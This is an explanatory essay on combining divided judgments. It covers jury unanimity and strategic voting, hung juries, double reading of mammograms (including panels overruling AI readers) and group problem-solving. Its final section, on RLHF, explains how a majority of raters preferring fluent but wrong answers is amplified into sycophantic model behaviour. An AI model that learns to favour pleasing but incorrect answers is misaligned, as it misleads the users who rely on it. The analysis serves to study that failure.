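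## Juries and the unanimity rule

People who rate notes on X vote alone and never have to answer anyone who disagrees. Jurors hear the same evidence and discuss it in one room. In American criminal trials, they can convict someone of a serious crime only if they all agree. This threshold is stricter than X's, but jurors can change one another's minds before the final vote. Everyone in the courtroom also knows when a jury has failed to agree.

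### Condorcet's theorem and the first ballot

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two answers, one of them correct, in which each member votes independently and has the same chance *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, a majority of any odd-numbered group of three or more is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the result reverses and a larger group is more reliably wrong.

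Suppose each of twelve jurors is right 80% of the time and they vote before talking to one another. If the defendant is guilty, all twelve vote to convict about 7% of the time (0.8^12), while at least seven do so about 98% of the time. If the defendant is innocent, at least seven vote to convict about 0.4% of the time, and all twelve do so in about 1 in 244 million trials.

On such a ballot, a unanimous jury would almost never convict an innocent defendant, but the rule would block 93% of deserved convictions. Where acquittal also requires unanimity, innocent defendants would suffer too, because all twelve jurors would vote to acquit only 7% of the time. A jury of six would agree on the right verdict 26% of the time. Consistent with this, *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) cites a review of earlier studies, which found that juries of twelve hang more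 often than juries of six.

Real juries deadlock far less often than 93% of the time. In research for the National Center for State Courts, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found an average deadlock rate of 6.2% in 30 large American counties. Deliberation explains much of the difference. Some of it also exists before deliberation, because jurors watch the same trial and strong evidence tends to convince nearly all of them. But jurors who share evidence can also share mistakes, as raters who share news sources can. For example, a lying witness may fool a jury of any size.

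### Strategic voting

*Convicting the Innocent* (1998), by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, argued that unanimity can fail even to protect innocent defendants, because it gives jurors a reason to vote against their own evidence. The argument relies on the fact that, under unanimity, a juror's vote decides the outcome only when all the other jurors vote to convict.

Suppose the same twelve jurors hear a case in which guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset. Each juror wants to convict only if at least 90% sure of guilt, and the jury acquits unless all twelve vote guilty. One juror's own reading of the evidence points to innocence. That juror's vote changes the result only if the other eleven all vote to convict, because any other vote to acquit would already free the defendant.

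If those eleven are voting honestly, eleven readings of the evidence point to guilt and one points to innocence. Each reading for guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), and the one for innocence divides them by four, which leaves odds of 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. A juror who thinks this through should vote to convict, even if their own reading of the evidence favors innocence.

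Every other juror who leans toward innocence can reason the same way. But if they all voted to convict, a guilty vote would carry no information and the jury would convict everybody. The stable outcome, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, lies in between. Jurors who lean toward guilt always vote to convict. Jurors who lean toward innocence vote to convict with a probability *s* that leaves them exactly 90% sure of guilt, or at odds of 9 to 1, when the other eleven vote to convict:

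1/4 × ((0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*))^11 = 9

The solution is *s* = 0.58, so these jurors vote against their own evidence more often than not.

Under majority rule, the same jurors have no such reason. A juror's vote is decisive when six of the other eleven vote to convict and five to acquit. If that juror's own reading points to guilt, the count becomes seven to five and the probability of guilt is 94%. If it points to innocence, the count becomes six to six and the probability is 50%. Each juror's best vote therefore still depends on their own evidence.

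| Rule for twelve jurors | How they vote | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (7 votes) | Honestly | 98% | 0.4% |
| Ten of twelve | Honestly | 56% | 1 in 221,000 |
| Unanimity | Honestly | 7% | 1 in 244 million |
| Unanimity | Strategically | 35% | 0.7% |

When jurors vote strategically, a unanimous jury is more likely than a majority-rule jury to convict an innocent defendant and to acquit a guilty one. As the jury grows, both error rates fall toward zero under majority rule, but under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent defendant rises slightly, toward 0.8%.

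The model leaves out two features of real trials, discussion and hung juries. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds both and concludes that jurors then have much less reason to vote strategically. In the example, if acquittal also needs twelve votes, a juror who leans toward innocence can be decisive either when the other eleven all want to convict or when they all want to acquit. Given this juror's own evidence, the second case is four times as likely as the first. A dishonest guilty vote would therefore turn a correct acquittal into a hung jury four times as often as it turned a hung jury into a correct conviction. The juror does better by voting honestly unless they care far more about convictions than acquittals.

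Discussion helps more simply by letting jurors share what they noticed and vote on the combined evidence, rather than guess at it from a hypothetical tie. This works less well if jurors want different outcomes, since one set on conviction may hide a doubt that would sway the others.

### A laboratory test

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the argument on groups of three and six people. Each person received a private clue about which of two states was true, and the group then voted under majority rule or unanimity. Some groups could deliberate first.

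Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted strategically, choosing the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to the prediction about verdicts, the groups reached fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

These two results are compatible because the chance of a unanimous conviction is the product of every juror's chance of voting guilty, so a modest departure from the theory has a large effect. In the twelve-juror example, if jurors leaning toward innocence vote to convict 40% of the time instead of 58%, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant drops from 0.7% to 0.04%, well below the 0.4% under majority rule. The temptation described by the theory is therefore real, but the prediction about innocent defendants holds only if jurors give in to it almost as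 often as the equilibrium requires. Real jurors also don't know how reliable their own impressions are, which makes the calculation harder for them than for laboratory subjects.

### From first vote to verdict

Researchers can rarely observe real deliberations. In 1955 a University of Chicago team recorded several federal juries, and the resulting protests led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room, according to *Jury Decision Making*, a research review by Dennis Devine and colleagues. Later work relies mainly on mock juries and on what jurors remember.

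The Chicago project also produced *The American Jury* (1966), for which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from two city courts about their first ballots. They found that the initial majority usually prevailed, and that a minority persuaded the majority in roughly one case in ten. They concluded that deliberation mattered little.

*The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, disputes that conclusion using data from felony trials in Los Angeles, Maricopa County in Arizona, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The researchers asked jurors how they first voted on the most serious charge and compared those votes with the jury's decision. The table gives the results for 307 juries.

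| First vote | Acquitted | Hung | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong majority to acquit | 67 | 1 | 3 |
| Slight majority to acquit | 29 | 7 | 9 |
| Evenly split | 21 | 7 | 23 |
| Slight majority to convict | 10 | 9 | 32 |
| Strong majority to convict | 11 | 1 | 77 |

When the first vote produced a majority, that side prevailed in 80% of cases, the minority prevailed in 13%, and the jury hung in 7%. The minority was therefore more likely to persuade the others than to deadlock the jury. Even when a strong majority initially favored conviction, the jury acquitted in 11 of 89 cases.

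These figures probably understate how much people change their minds. Only about two in ten jurors recalled voting at the start, and four in ten said the first vote came in the middle of deliberations or later, when some jurors had presumably already changed their minds. The data don't show whether the minorities that won were right or merely more stubborn.

Mock juries lean toward acquittal. In studies that Hans and colleagues describe, a two-thirds majority for acquittal got its verdict 94% of the time, compared with 67% for a two-thirds majority for conviction. Real juries show the same tendency only weakly. In the table, minorities that favoured acquittal won 15% of the time, and minorities that favoured conviction won 10% of the time. This difference could easily be due to chance.

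### What unanimity does to the discussion

Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington compared mock juries under unanimous and non-unanimous rules in *Inside the Jury* (1983). They distinguished verdict-driven deliberation, in which jurors begin with a public ballot and then argue for their side, from evidence-driven deliberation, in which jurors first try to work out what happened and vote later.

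According to Hannaford-Agor and colleagues' summary of the work, unanimity encouraged the evidence-driven style of deliberation. Juries that needed only a majority or supermajority deliberated for less time and often stopped once they had enough votes, even if the remaining jurors had more to say. A unanimity rule gives each juror a veto, so the others have to answer that juror's objection.

Verdict-driven juries were also more likely to deadlock. Similarly, in the four-city study, members of hung juries reported an earlier first vote than members of juries that reached a verdict. Announcing a position early may make people reluctant to abandon it, or jurors who can see that they are divided could be calling a vote sooner. Community Notes also collects votes first, and most of its raters never get to the discussion.

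Chen (2002) reports in *Judging the Jury Vote* that Feddersen said unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some had thought. A juror who knows that one vote can block the verdict has less need to persuade anyone. The mock-jury evidence favours the view that unanimity promotes discussion, though longer and more thorough discussion does not guarantee a more accurate verdict.

### Why juries hang

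Most hung juries begin with a substantial split. In the table above, only two of the 25 hung juries started with a strong majority. Kalven and Zeisel found that 42% of hung juries ended with only one or two holdouts, and Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found the same share in their four cities (18 of 43 cases). But Kalven and Zeisel also found that these holdouts usually had others on their side at the start.

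Ambiguous evidence explains much of the disagreement. In Kalven and Zeisel's study, juries hung in 10% of the cases that the judge considered close, 5% of those considered clear but complicated, and 2% of those considered clear and easy to follow. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues had jurors rate how ambiguous the evidence was, and none of the juries in the least ambiguous group of cases hung. Jurors who have just deadlocked may remember the evidence as more ambiguous than it seemed at the time, but Kalven and Zeisel found the same pattern using ratings from judges, who had no vote to defend.

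Juries were also more likely to hang when their members thought the legally correct outcome was unfair. Conflict among jurors was another strong predictor, although it is as likely to result from deadlock as to cause it.

The same rule can produce very different amounts of deadlock. Among the large counties, the share of hung juries ranged from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles County. In federal criminal trials it averaged 2.5% from 1980 to 1997, according to the National Institute of Justice, which funded the study. Some of this variation comes from different definitions of a hung jury. In the four cities, 7.5% of juries hung on every charge, but 12.8% hung on at least one. Prosecutors' choices probably account for some of the rest, since an office that takes weak cases to trial should expect more divided juries. If the deadlock rate is high, it may be worth examining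 which cases reach the jury before lowering the threshold.

### *Ramos v. Louisiana*

Until 2020, two states let juries convict people of serious crimes without unanimity. A Louisiana jury found Evangelisto Ramos guilty by ten votes to two, and the court sentenced him to life in prison without parole. In the other 48 states and in federal court, a single vote to acquit would have prevented the conviction.

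Ramos appealed, and the US Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020). The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees "an impartial jury" but doesn't mention unanimity. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, reasoned that courts had already required unanimous verdicts for about 400 years when the states ratified the amendment in 1791, so the right to a jury trial included the right to a unanimous verdict. The Court had also said so 13 times in more than 120 years.

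The obstacle was *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), in which the Court had allowed non-unanimous verdicts. Four justices in that case weighed unanimity's costs against its benefits. They saw little difference between requiring ten votes and requiring twelve, and they thought states could reasonably want fewer hung juries. Gorsuch objected that they had counted every hung jury avoided as a gain. He asked who can say "whether any particular hung jury is a waste," since the jurors may have been doing exactly what a jury is meant to do.

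Gorsuch's deeper objection was that judges should not weigh up a right that the Constitution already guarantees. The decision therefore does not settle whether unanimous juries are more accurate. He mentioned research suggesting that they deliberate more thoroughly, but the outcome did not depend on it.

The 1972 justices had also argued about who gains from a lower threshold, with both sides citing Kalven and Zeisel. Justice Lewis Powell noted that juries hung in 5.6% of trials where the law required unanimity and about 3% where it did not, and he considered the difference too small to condemn non-unanimous verdicts. Justice William Douglas replied that the extra verdicts would mostly be convictions. Among hung juries with one or two holdouts, majorities for conviction outnumbered majorities for acquittal by 4.25 to 1, while among unanimous verdicts, convictions outnumbered acquittals by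 just under 2 to 1. The 4.25 to 1 ratio is based on only about 20 juries. Hans and colleagues add that a jury under a ten-vote rule would deliberate differently, so nobody can predict its verdict by discounting the holdouts on a jury that had to be unanimous.

The history of the two states' rules shows how a threshold can deprive a minority of influence without mentioning it. Louisiana adopted non-unanimous verdicts at an 1898 convention whose stated purpose was to establish white supremacy. The US Senate had just called for an investigation into whether the state was keeping Black people off juries, and the delegates knew that the Supreme Court would strike down open exclusion. They instead permitted ten-to-two verdicts so that a jury could convict over the objections of one or two Black members. Oregon courts have likewise acknowledged that race was a motive for that state's rule from the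 1930s.

Even a ten-of-twelve rule lets a jury reach a verdict without the agreement of a group that holds only two seats. Unanimity protects such a group, as would a cross-group rule that required its agreement. For a small group on a panel of raters, the percentage a supermajority rule requires matters less than whether the group has enough members to block a decision.

Three justices dissented, mainly because they thought the Court should stand by *Apodaca*. They also criticised the discussion of the laws' racist origins, pointing out that both states had later re-enacted their rules without any such motive. Gorsuch conceded that a state with entirely benign reasons would still have violated the Sixth Amendment. The ruling also left Louisiana and Oregon facing retrials of people whose appeals from non-unanimous convictions were still pending.

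### After a deadlock

When a jury cannot agree, the judge declares a mistrial. The prosecution may then try the case again before a new jury, because the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence does not apply. A study of California cases from the early 1970s, which Hannaford-Agor and colleagues cite, found that prosecutors dismissed 26% of cases after a hung jury and settled 41% through plea agreements. About a third went to a second trial.

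When a jury deadlocks, the veto therefore often delays or softens a conviction without preventing it. The National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries* reports that 71% of felony jury trials end in conviction. If juries convicted at that rate in retrials, about 64% of the California cases would have ended in a guilty plea or verdict. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different decades, and some of the pleas will have been to lesser charges.

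On X, by contrast, a deadlocked note stays undecided, and nobody has to choose between dropping the matter and gathering better evidence. However, courts handle individual deadlocks better than they track them. Many do not record hung juries at all, because a mistrial does not end a case.

Judges also have ways of helping a divided jury before giving up, traditionally the Allen charge, named after an 1896 Supreme Court case. The judge tells jurors in the minority to reconsider their view because the majority disagrees, but adds that nobody should simply give in. The judge is asking them to treat the vote count as evidence. Psychologists distinguish such normative influence, in which people conform to avoid rejection, from informational influence, in which an argument convinces them. The American Bar Association recommends a milder instruction addressed to the whole jury.

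Since 1995, a deadlocked jury in Arizona has been able to tell the judge and lawyers which issues still divide it, and the court may then allow more evidence or argument on those issues. Judges have reported anecdotally that this often prevents a mistrial. The approach is attractive because it keeps the threshold and gives jurors a new reason to agree, whereas the Allen charge mainly pressures the outnumbered jurors.

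### Were the holdouts right?

The best available comparison is with the judge who heard the same case. Kalven and Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 trials what verdict they would have given. The juries hung in 5.5% of those trials, and the judge would have convicted in four-fifths of the hung cases. Where the researchers knew the final vote, 63% of hung juries had a majority for conviction and 24% for acquittal. Most holdouts for acquittal were therefore mistaken, if the judges' verdicts were correct.

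But a judge's opinion is just one more opinion, from someone with a different background from the jurors and long experience of defendants who turn out to be guilty. Judges and jurors also see the same trial differently. In about three-quarters of the trials in the four-city study, the judge rated the case as less complex than the jury did.

Retrials offer another check on whether holdouts were right. According to Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, retried cases tend to end much as first trials do. If holdouts for acquittal had usually spotted a fatal weakness in the case, retrials should produce more acquittals than first trials do. But prosecutors choose which cases to retry, and they can drop the ones where the holdouts' doubts were valid. They may also return with stronger evidence, so a conviction at the second trial does not prove that the first jury should have convicted.

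Exonerations come closer to an independent standard. If a Louisiana jury convicted someone by ten votes to two and DNA evidence later cleared that person, the two dissenters were right, and their judgment was minority-correct in the strict sense. Such cases can prove that minorities are sometimes right, but not how often, because they exclude dissenters who wrongly voted to acquit and hung juries where no conviction followed.

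It is also somewhat unclear what it means for a holdout to be "right". A jury decides whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a holdout who finds the evidence insufficient can be correct even if later evidence shows that the defendant committed the crime. A holdout who thinks the law is unjust may not dispute the evidence at all.

Economists William Neilson and Harold Winter defend hung juries with an argument that does not depend on which jurors were right. Forcing a divided jury to reach a verdict would save the cost of a retrial, but some of the additional verdicts would be wrong, and wrongful convictions and acquittals also do harm. Their argument is strongest when jurors disagree because the evidence is weak, as often seems to be the case. It is weaker when the evidence was good and one juror would not consider it, because the retrial then takes time and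 money and puts victims and witnesses through the case again.

Courts cannot measure how often each of these happens, because most trials never produce a known answer to check the jurors against. Researchers can measure this for problem-solving groups, and for medical panels when later tests confirm or refute the diagnosis.

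## Expert panels whose decisions can be checked later

In many breast screening programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Cancers found by those tests, or diagnosed over the next few years, show which reader was right.

A recall that finds no cancer is a false alarm. If the programme does not recall a woman, by default it invites her again two or three years later. An interval cancer is one found between screenings.

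### Combining two readers

The most permissive rule is to recall a woman if either reader flags her mammogram, and the strictest is to recall her only if both do. European guidelines suggest a middle course, in which the readers discuss disputed cases in a consensus meeting or someone else arbitrates. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes 46 English centres, of which 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. This is a form of adjudication, although a third reader looking at the same images has little new evidence, so their decision is close to a third vote.

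Readers agree on most women because most mammograms look clearly normal. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) examined 401,682 English screenings in which neither reader could see the other's decision. The readers agreed 96.4% of the time, but when at least one wanted a recall, they disagreed in 53% of cases (14,262 of 26,929). Only 4.8% of the women they disagreed about had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening, so a reader who was alone in wanting a recall was usually mistaken. Even so, those with cancer in this group made up 17% of all the women with cancer whom at least one reader had wanted to recall.

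With arbitration, two mammogram readers can raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer cancers than one. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) found that, among 805,206 English women, the first reader alone would have recalled 4.76%. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration lowered it to 4.08%. Of the 7,055 cancers, the second reader caught 627 (8.9%) that the first had missed.

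These benefits depend partly on the readers judging independently. Cooper and colleagues found that when the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that decision and 33.0% if they could. Many centres arbitrate only disagreements, so when the second reader goes along with a recall, the case can skip arbitration. The centres that hid the decision also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap.

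### What the Norwegian panels dismissed

Norway's breast screening records show what happened after panels overruled a radiologist. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017. Two radiologists each scored every breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher from either one sent the case to a consensus meeting. If the two could not agree there, they consulted a third.

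The two readers disagreed about 35,818 women (7.4%). The meetings recalled 8,810 of them and found 697 cancers, 23% of all the cancers that screening detected. They dismissed the other 27,008 women, of whom 340 were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening, two years later. Almost 99% of the dismissals therefore look correct. But the meetings dismissed 33% of the 1,037 women with cancer whom only one reader had flagged.

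The true suppression rate is probably lower, because some of those 340 cancers may not have been visible yet, or may have been somewhere other than the spot that worried the reader. Among women whom neither reader had flagged, 0.55% were diagnosed with cancer in the same period. At that rate, about 147 of the dismissed women would have been diagnosed anyway. Subtracting them leaves 193 cancers that the lone reader may have spotted, and a suppression rate of about 22%.

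The table compares three rules using the same Norwegian data. The ranges depend on how many of the later cancers would have been found by further tests at the time.

| Rule, per 1,000 women | Recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only if both readers flag | 29 | 4.8–4.9 | 24 |
| Consensus meeting, with a third reader if needed (actual rule) | 41 | 6.2 | 34 |
| Recall if either reader flags | 103 | 6.2–7.0 | 96 |

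The meetings found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than requiring both flags would have, with seven or eight extra false alarms for each additional cancer. Recalling every woman with at least one flag would have found at most another 0.8 per 1,000, with at least 76 extra false alarms for each. The 0.8 limit is approximate because about a fifth of the women had no later screening in the data.

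Most of the extra cancers found under the permissive rule would have come to light within two years anyway, so the rule's benefit is earlier diagnosis, which can matter a great deal. Among women whose invasive interval cancer followed a dismissal, 42% had cancer in their lymph nodes, compared with 16% of those whose invasive cancer was found at screening after only one reader had flagged it. The delay may not explain the whole gap, because fast-growing tumours are more likely to appear between screenings. Earlier diagnosis also has a drawback, because some small cancers would never have harmed the patient, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment.

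The consensus rule causes only a small share of the cancers that screening misses. In Norway, neither reader had flagged 735 of the 911 interval cancers (81%), so no rule for combining their votes would have caught them. Consensus meetings had dismissed 117 (12.8%). The share was similar in a Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Panels there had discussed 26.1% of interval cancers at the previous screening and sent 13.5% for further investigation, so they had dismissed the other 12.6%.

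### A flag can mean a doubt or a decision

The permissive rule looks wasteful in the table partly because Norwegian readers flag cases so readily. They know that a score of 2 leads to a discussion, and they would probably give that score less often if it led straight to a recall.

One Dutch region recalls every woman whom either reader flags. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 screenings there. Screening led to 36 recalls and found 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate was about a third of what the Norwegian data would predict for this rule. The second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms, or between six and seven per extra cancer. Of the 612 women whom only the second reader recalled, 422 needed just more imaging and 190 had a biopsy. The comparison shows that a low threshold for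 agreement can work well if people flag only cases they would act on. It doesn't prove that the Dutch rule is better, because the populations differ.

Norway has also become more selective. In 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, 7.2% of screenings went to a consensus meeting and 3.2% led to a recall, while the cancer detection rate was 6.3 per 1,000, about the same as before.

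An earlier Dutch study, *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004), followed 65,779 women. The two readers disagreed about 332 of them (0.5%) and settled 149 of those cases by discussion. The remaining 183 went to a panel of three other radiologists, where one vote was enough to refer a woman for tests. The panel referred 89 women, 20 of whom had cancer. Of the 94 it did not refer, three had cancer at the disputed spot two years later.

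This panel prevented 91 false alarms and missed three of 23 cancers, or 13%. The researchers checked the location, so the 13% figure avoids the main problem with the Norwegian estimate, but it rests on very few cancers. In a larger Danish study, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbitrators caught 91.2% of the cancers that reached them and cleared 52.5% of the women without cancer.

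### Overruling an AI reader

Some programmes have begun to use AI as one of the readers, with people deciding how to act on its flags. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a consensus discussion considered every woman flagged by at least one of them. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared the outcomes of the different kinds of flag.

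| Flagged by | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists but not AI | 629 | 360 (57%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (39%) | 61 (25%) |

The panels recalled women three times as often when only a radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had, yet the AI's lone flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. The panels seem to have required more convincing signs before acting on the AI's flags. Some of the AI flags they dismissed were probably correct, but the number can't be determined from these figures, which include only cancers found after a recall.

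Cases flagged by the AI and one radiologist were also much more likely to be cancer than cases flagged by two radiologists but not the AI. This may be because people with similar training make similar mistakes, which is also the reason for requiring agreement across groups. Or this AI may simply have been more accurate than a typical radiologist, in which case a flag would be less likely to be correct if the AI had not flagged the same case, no matter who raised it.

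An English study used long-term follow-up to check the dismissed flags as well. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took past mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second reader's decision with a Google AI system's. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated, without affecting anyone's care. They overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false flags, but also 93 correct ones, 80 of which were for cancers that the original screening had missed.

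Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of those found at the next screening. After arbitration, only 9% and 8% were still flagged. Arbitration removed most of the chance the AI had provided to find these cancers up to three years earlier. The readers' caution is understandable, since more than nine in ten of the cases they arbitrated involved no cancer, and they prevented about 25 false alarms for each correct flag they dismissed.

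In many of the 93 cases, the AI had also given readers poor reasons. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and in most of the rest it had marked the cancer along with other areas. The system showed no confidence score and did not compare the images with earlier ones. Readers often had the earlier images, and an unchanged spot may have reassured them.

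AI can also prompt an individual reader to reconsider before any panel meets. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German system that alerts radiologists when they clear an image it rates as highly suspicious, and marks the suspicious area. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The study does not report how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer.

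Adding a reader also creates work. In another German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), an AI third reader raised the number of cases for consensus meetings from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838. The AI found ten cancers, out of 115 in total, that both radiologists had missed. It missed 13 that at least one radiologist caught, including four of an aggressive type.

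### When one correct member is enough

Psychologists have studied the same problem with puzzles whose answers they know in advance. Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues asked how many members of a group must have the right answer before the whole group adopts it.

Suppose each person has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone. If one correct member is enough, 83% of five-person groups should solve it. If a correct member needs support from another correct member, the figure falls to 47%, and if the group follows its majority, to 16%. Researchers can compare real groups' results with these predictions to see which pattern the groups follow.

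Laughlin and Alan Ellis found in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986) that one correct member was generally enough for a group to solve a mathematics problem. On verbal analogies, Laughlin and John Adamopoulos (1980) had found that a correct member usually needed a second person who also had the answer. When a question has no provably correct answer, groups tend to follow their majority, as most juries do.

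Laughlin and Ellis attributed the difference to how demonstrable the answer is, meaning how easily someone who has it can prove it to the others. They gave four conditions for demonstrability. The group must share a system for judging answers, such as the rules of arithmetic, and must have enough information to reach a solution. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when they see it, and the member who is right needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

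An answer can therefore be certain without being demonstrable to a particular group. A proof that only one member can follow gives the others no more reason to change their minds than a confident guess would. A correct minority may benefit more from showing its evidence in a form that others can check than from gaining one or two extra votes.

The AI flags in Warren and colleagues' study often failed the last condition because the system could draw a box but could not explain what looked wrong inside it or answer an objection. A radiologist in a consensus meeting can do both, which may partly explain why panels trust a lone human flag more than a lone AI flag.

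### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also fail because the decisive facts never come up. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three fictional candidates for student president. One candidate was the best on the full set of facts. When every student had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. These groups still held all the facts between them, but only 18% chose the best candidate.

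Part of the reason is probability. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Students also began the discussion with a preference based on their partial information and tended to argue for it.

The result has held up well. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* and found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best answer when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them. Doctors show the same habit. When James Larson and colleagues (1996) gave members of medical teams slightly different videos of a patient interview, the teams discussed the details everyone had seen more often, and earlier, than those only one member had seen.

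A group's beliefs about its task also affect its accuracy. Stasser and Dennis Stewart (1992) gave groups a murder mystery with the clues divided among the members. Groups that believed the clues were sufficient to identify the culprit did so more often than groups that thought they might have to make a judgment call. People seem to search harder for missing evidence when they expect it to settle the question.

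Two radiologists reading the same images have mostly the same information, and they meet Laughlin and Ellis's conditions unusually well. They have similar training, accept the biopsy result as final, and want to find cancers without alarming healthy women. No political side loses when the panel overrules a radiologist. In the better estimates, panels dismissed roughly 10% to 20% of correct flags. Political camps judging a contested claim would therefore probably dismiss a larger share.

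Raters on X often lack even a shared system for judging answers. Anyone could check the simple arithmetic behind the Los Angeles vote count, but only people who accepted the county's records as evidence could find it convincing.

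## Split ratings in the training of language models

A later biopsy can show that an outvoted radiologist was right, but people who rate chatbot answers rarely get such a check. A training pipeline can turn their votes into a reward without anyone finding out whether those votes were correct.

### From votes to a reward

In RLHF, raters usually choose the better of two answers. When several people have rated the same pair, the developer must combine their choices before training the reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) examines this step. Often there is nothing to combine, because standard practice treats one rating per pair as enough (Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from the same choices without a separate reward model.

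Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

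Suppose ten people compare a fluent but wrong answer to a factual question with a clumsy but correct one, and seven prefer the wrong one. If the developer pools all ten votes, the best fit is a 70% predicted probability that a rater prefers the wrong answer, which gives that answer a lead of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in log-odds. Collecting one rating each on many similar pairs has much the same effect, since about 70% of the labels will favour the wrong answer.

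When most of ten raters prefer the wrong one of two answers, a majority label records only which answer won, so the pair looks the same as one on which all ten agreed. A model trained on that label alone would keep widening the wrong answer's lead in score without limit. In practice, other data and limits on training restrict how far the lead grows.

Consider a pair of outputs where seven of ten raters prefer the worse one. A rule requiring 80% agreement drops the pair, so the model learns from none of the ratings. That is better than training it on the majority's wrong label. If the seven had been right, the same rule would have discarded a correct label.

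An agreement filter gives less protection against a mistaken majority than this example suggests, because the vote on any one pair depends partly on which raters are chosen. If 70% of all potential raters prefer the wrong answer on a certain kind of question, at least eight out of ten raters will prefer it on 38% of such pairs, and at least eight will prefer the right answer on only 0.2%. The filter drops most of these pairs, but more than 99% of those it keeps have the wrong label.

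Requiring three raters to agree keeps 37% of the pairs, and 93% of those are labeled wrongly. A reward model trained on them would score wrong answers about 2.5 higher than right ones, three times the gap from pooled votes.

### From a reward to a habit

Pooling votes preserves the split in the reward, but may not preserve it in the model's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a standard formula for an idealised version of RLHF, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*β* × reward). *β* measures how hard training pushes the model toward high rewards. In the example, training multiplies the odds of giving the wrong answer instead of the right one by (7/3)^*β*.

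The table shows how often a model that can give only these two answers would choose the wrong one.

| Strength of training (*β*) | Model that was wrong 50% of the time | Model that was wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 2 | 84% | 38% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

Under strong training, a 7–3 split among raters can produce almost the same behaviour in a language model as a unanimous vote. Dropping the pair of responses from the training data would leave the reward model and the language model unchanged, unless the reward model had learned from other pairs to favour fluent but incorrect answers.

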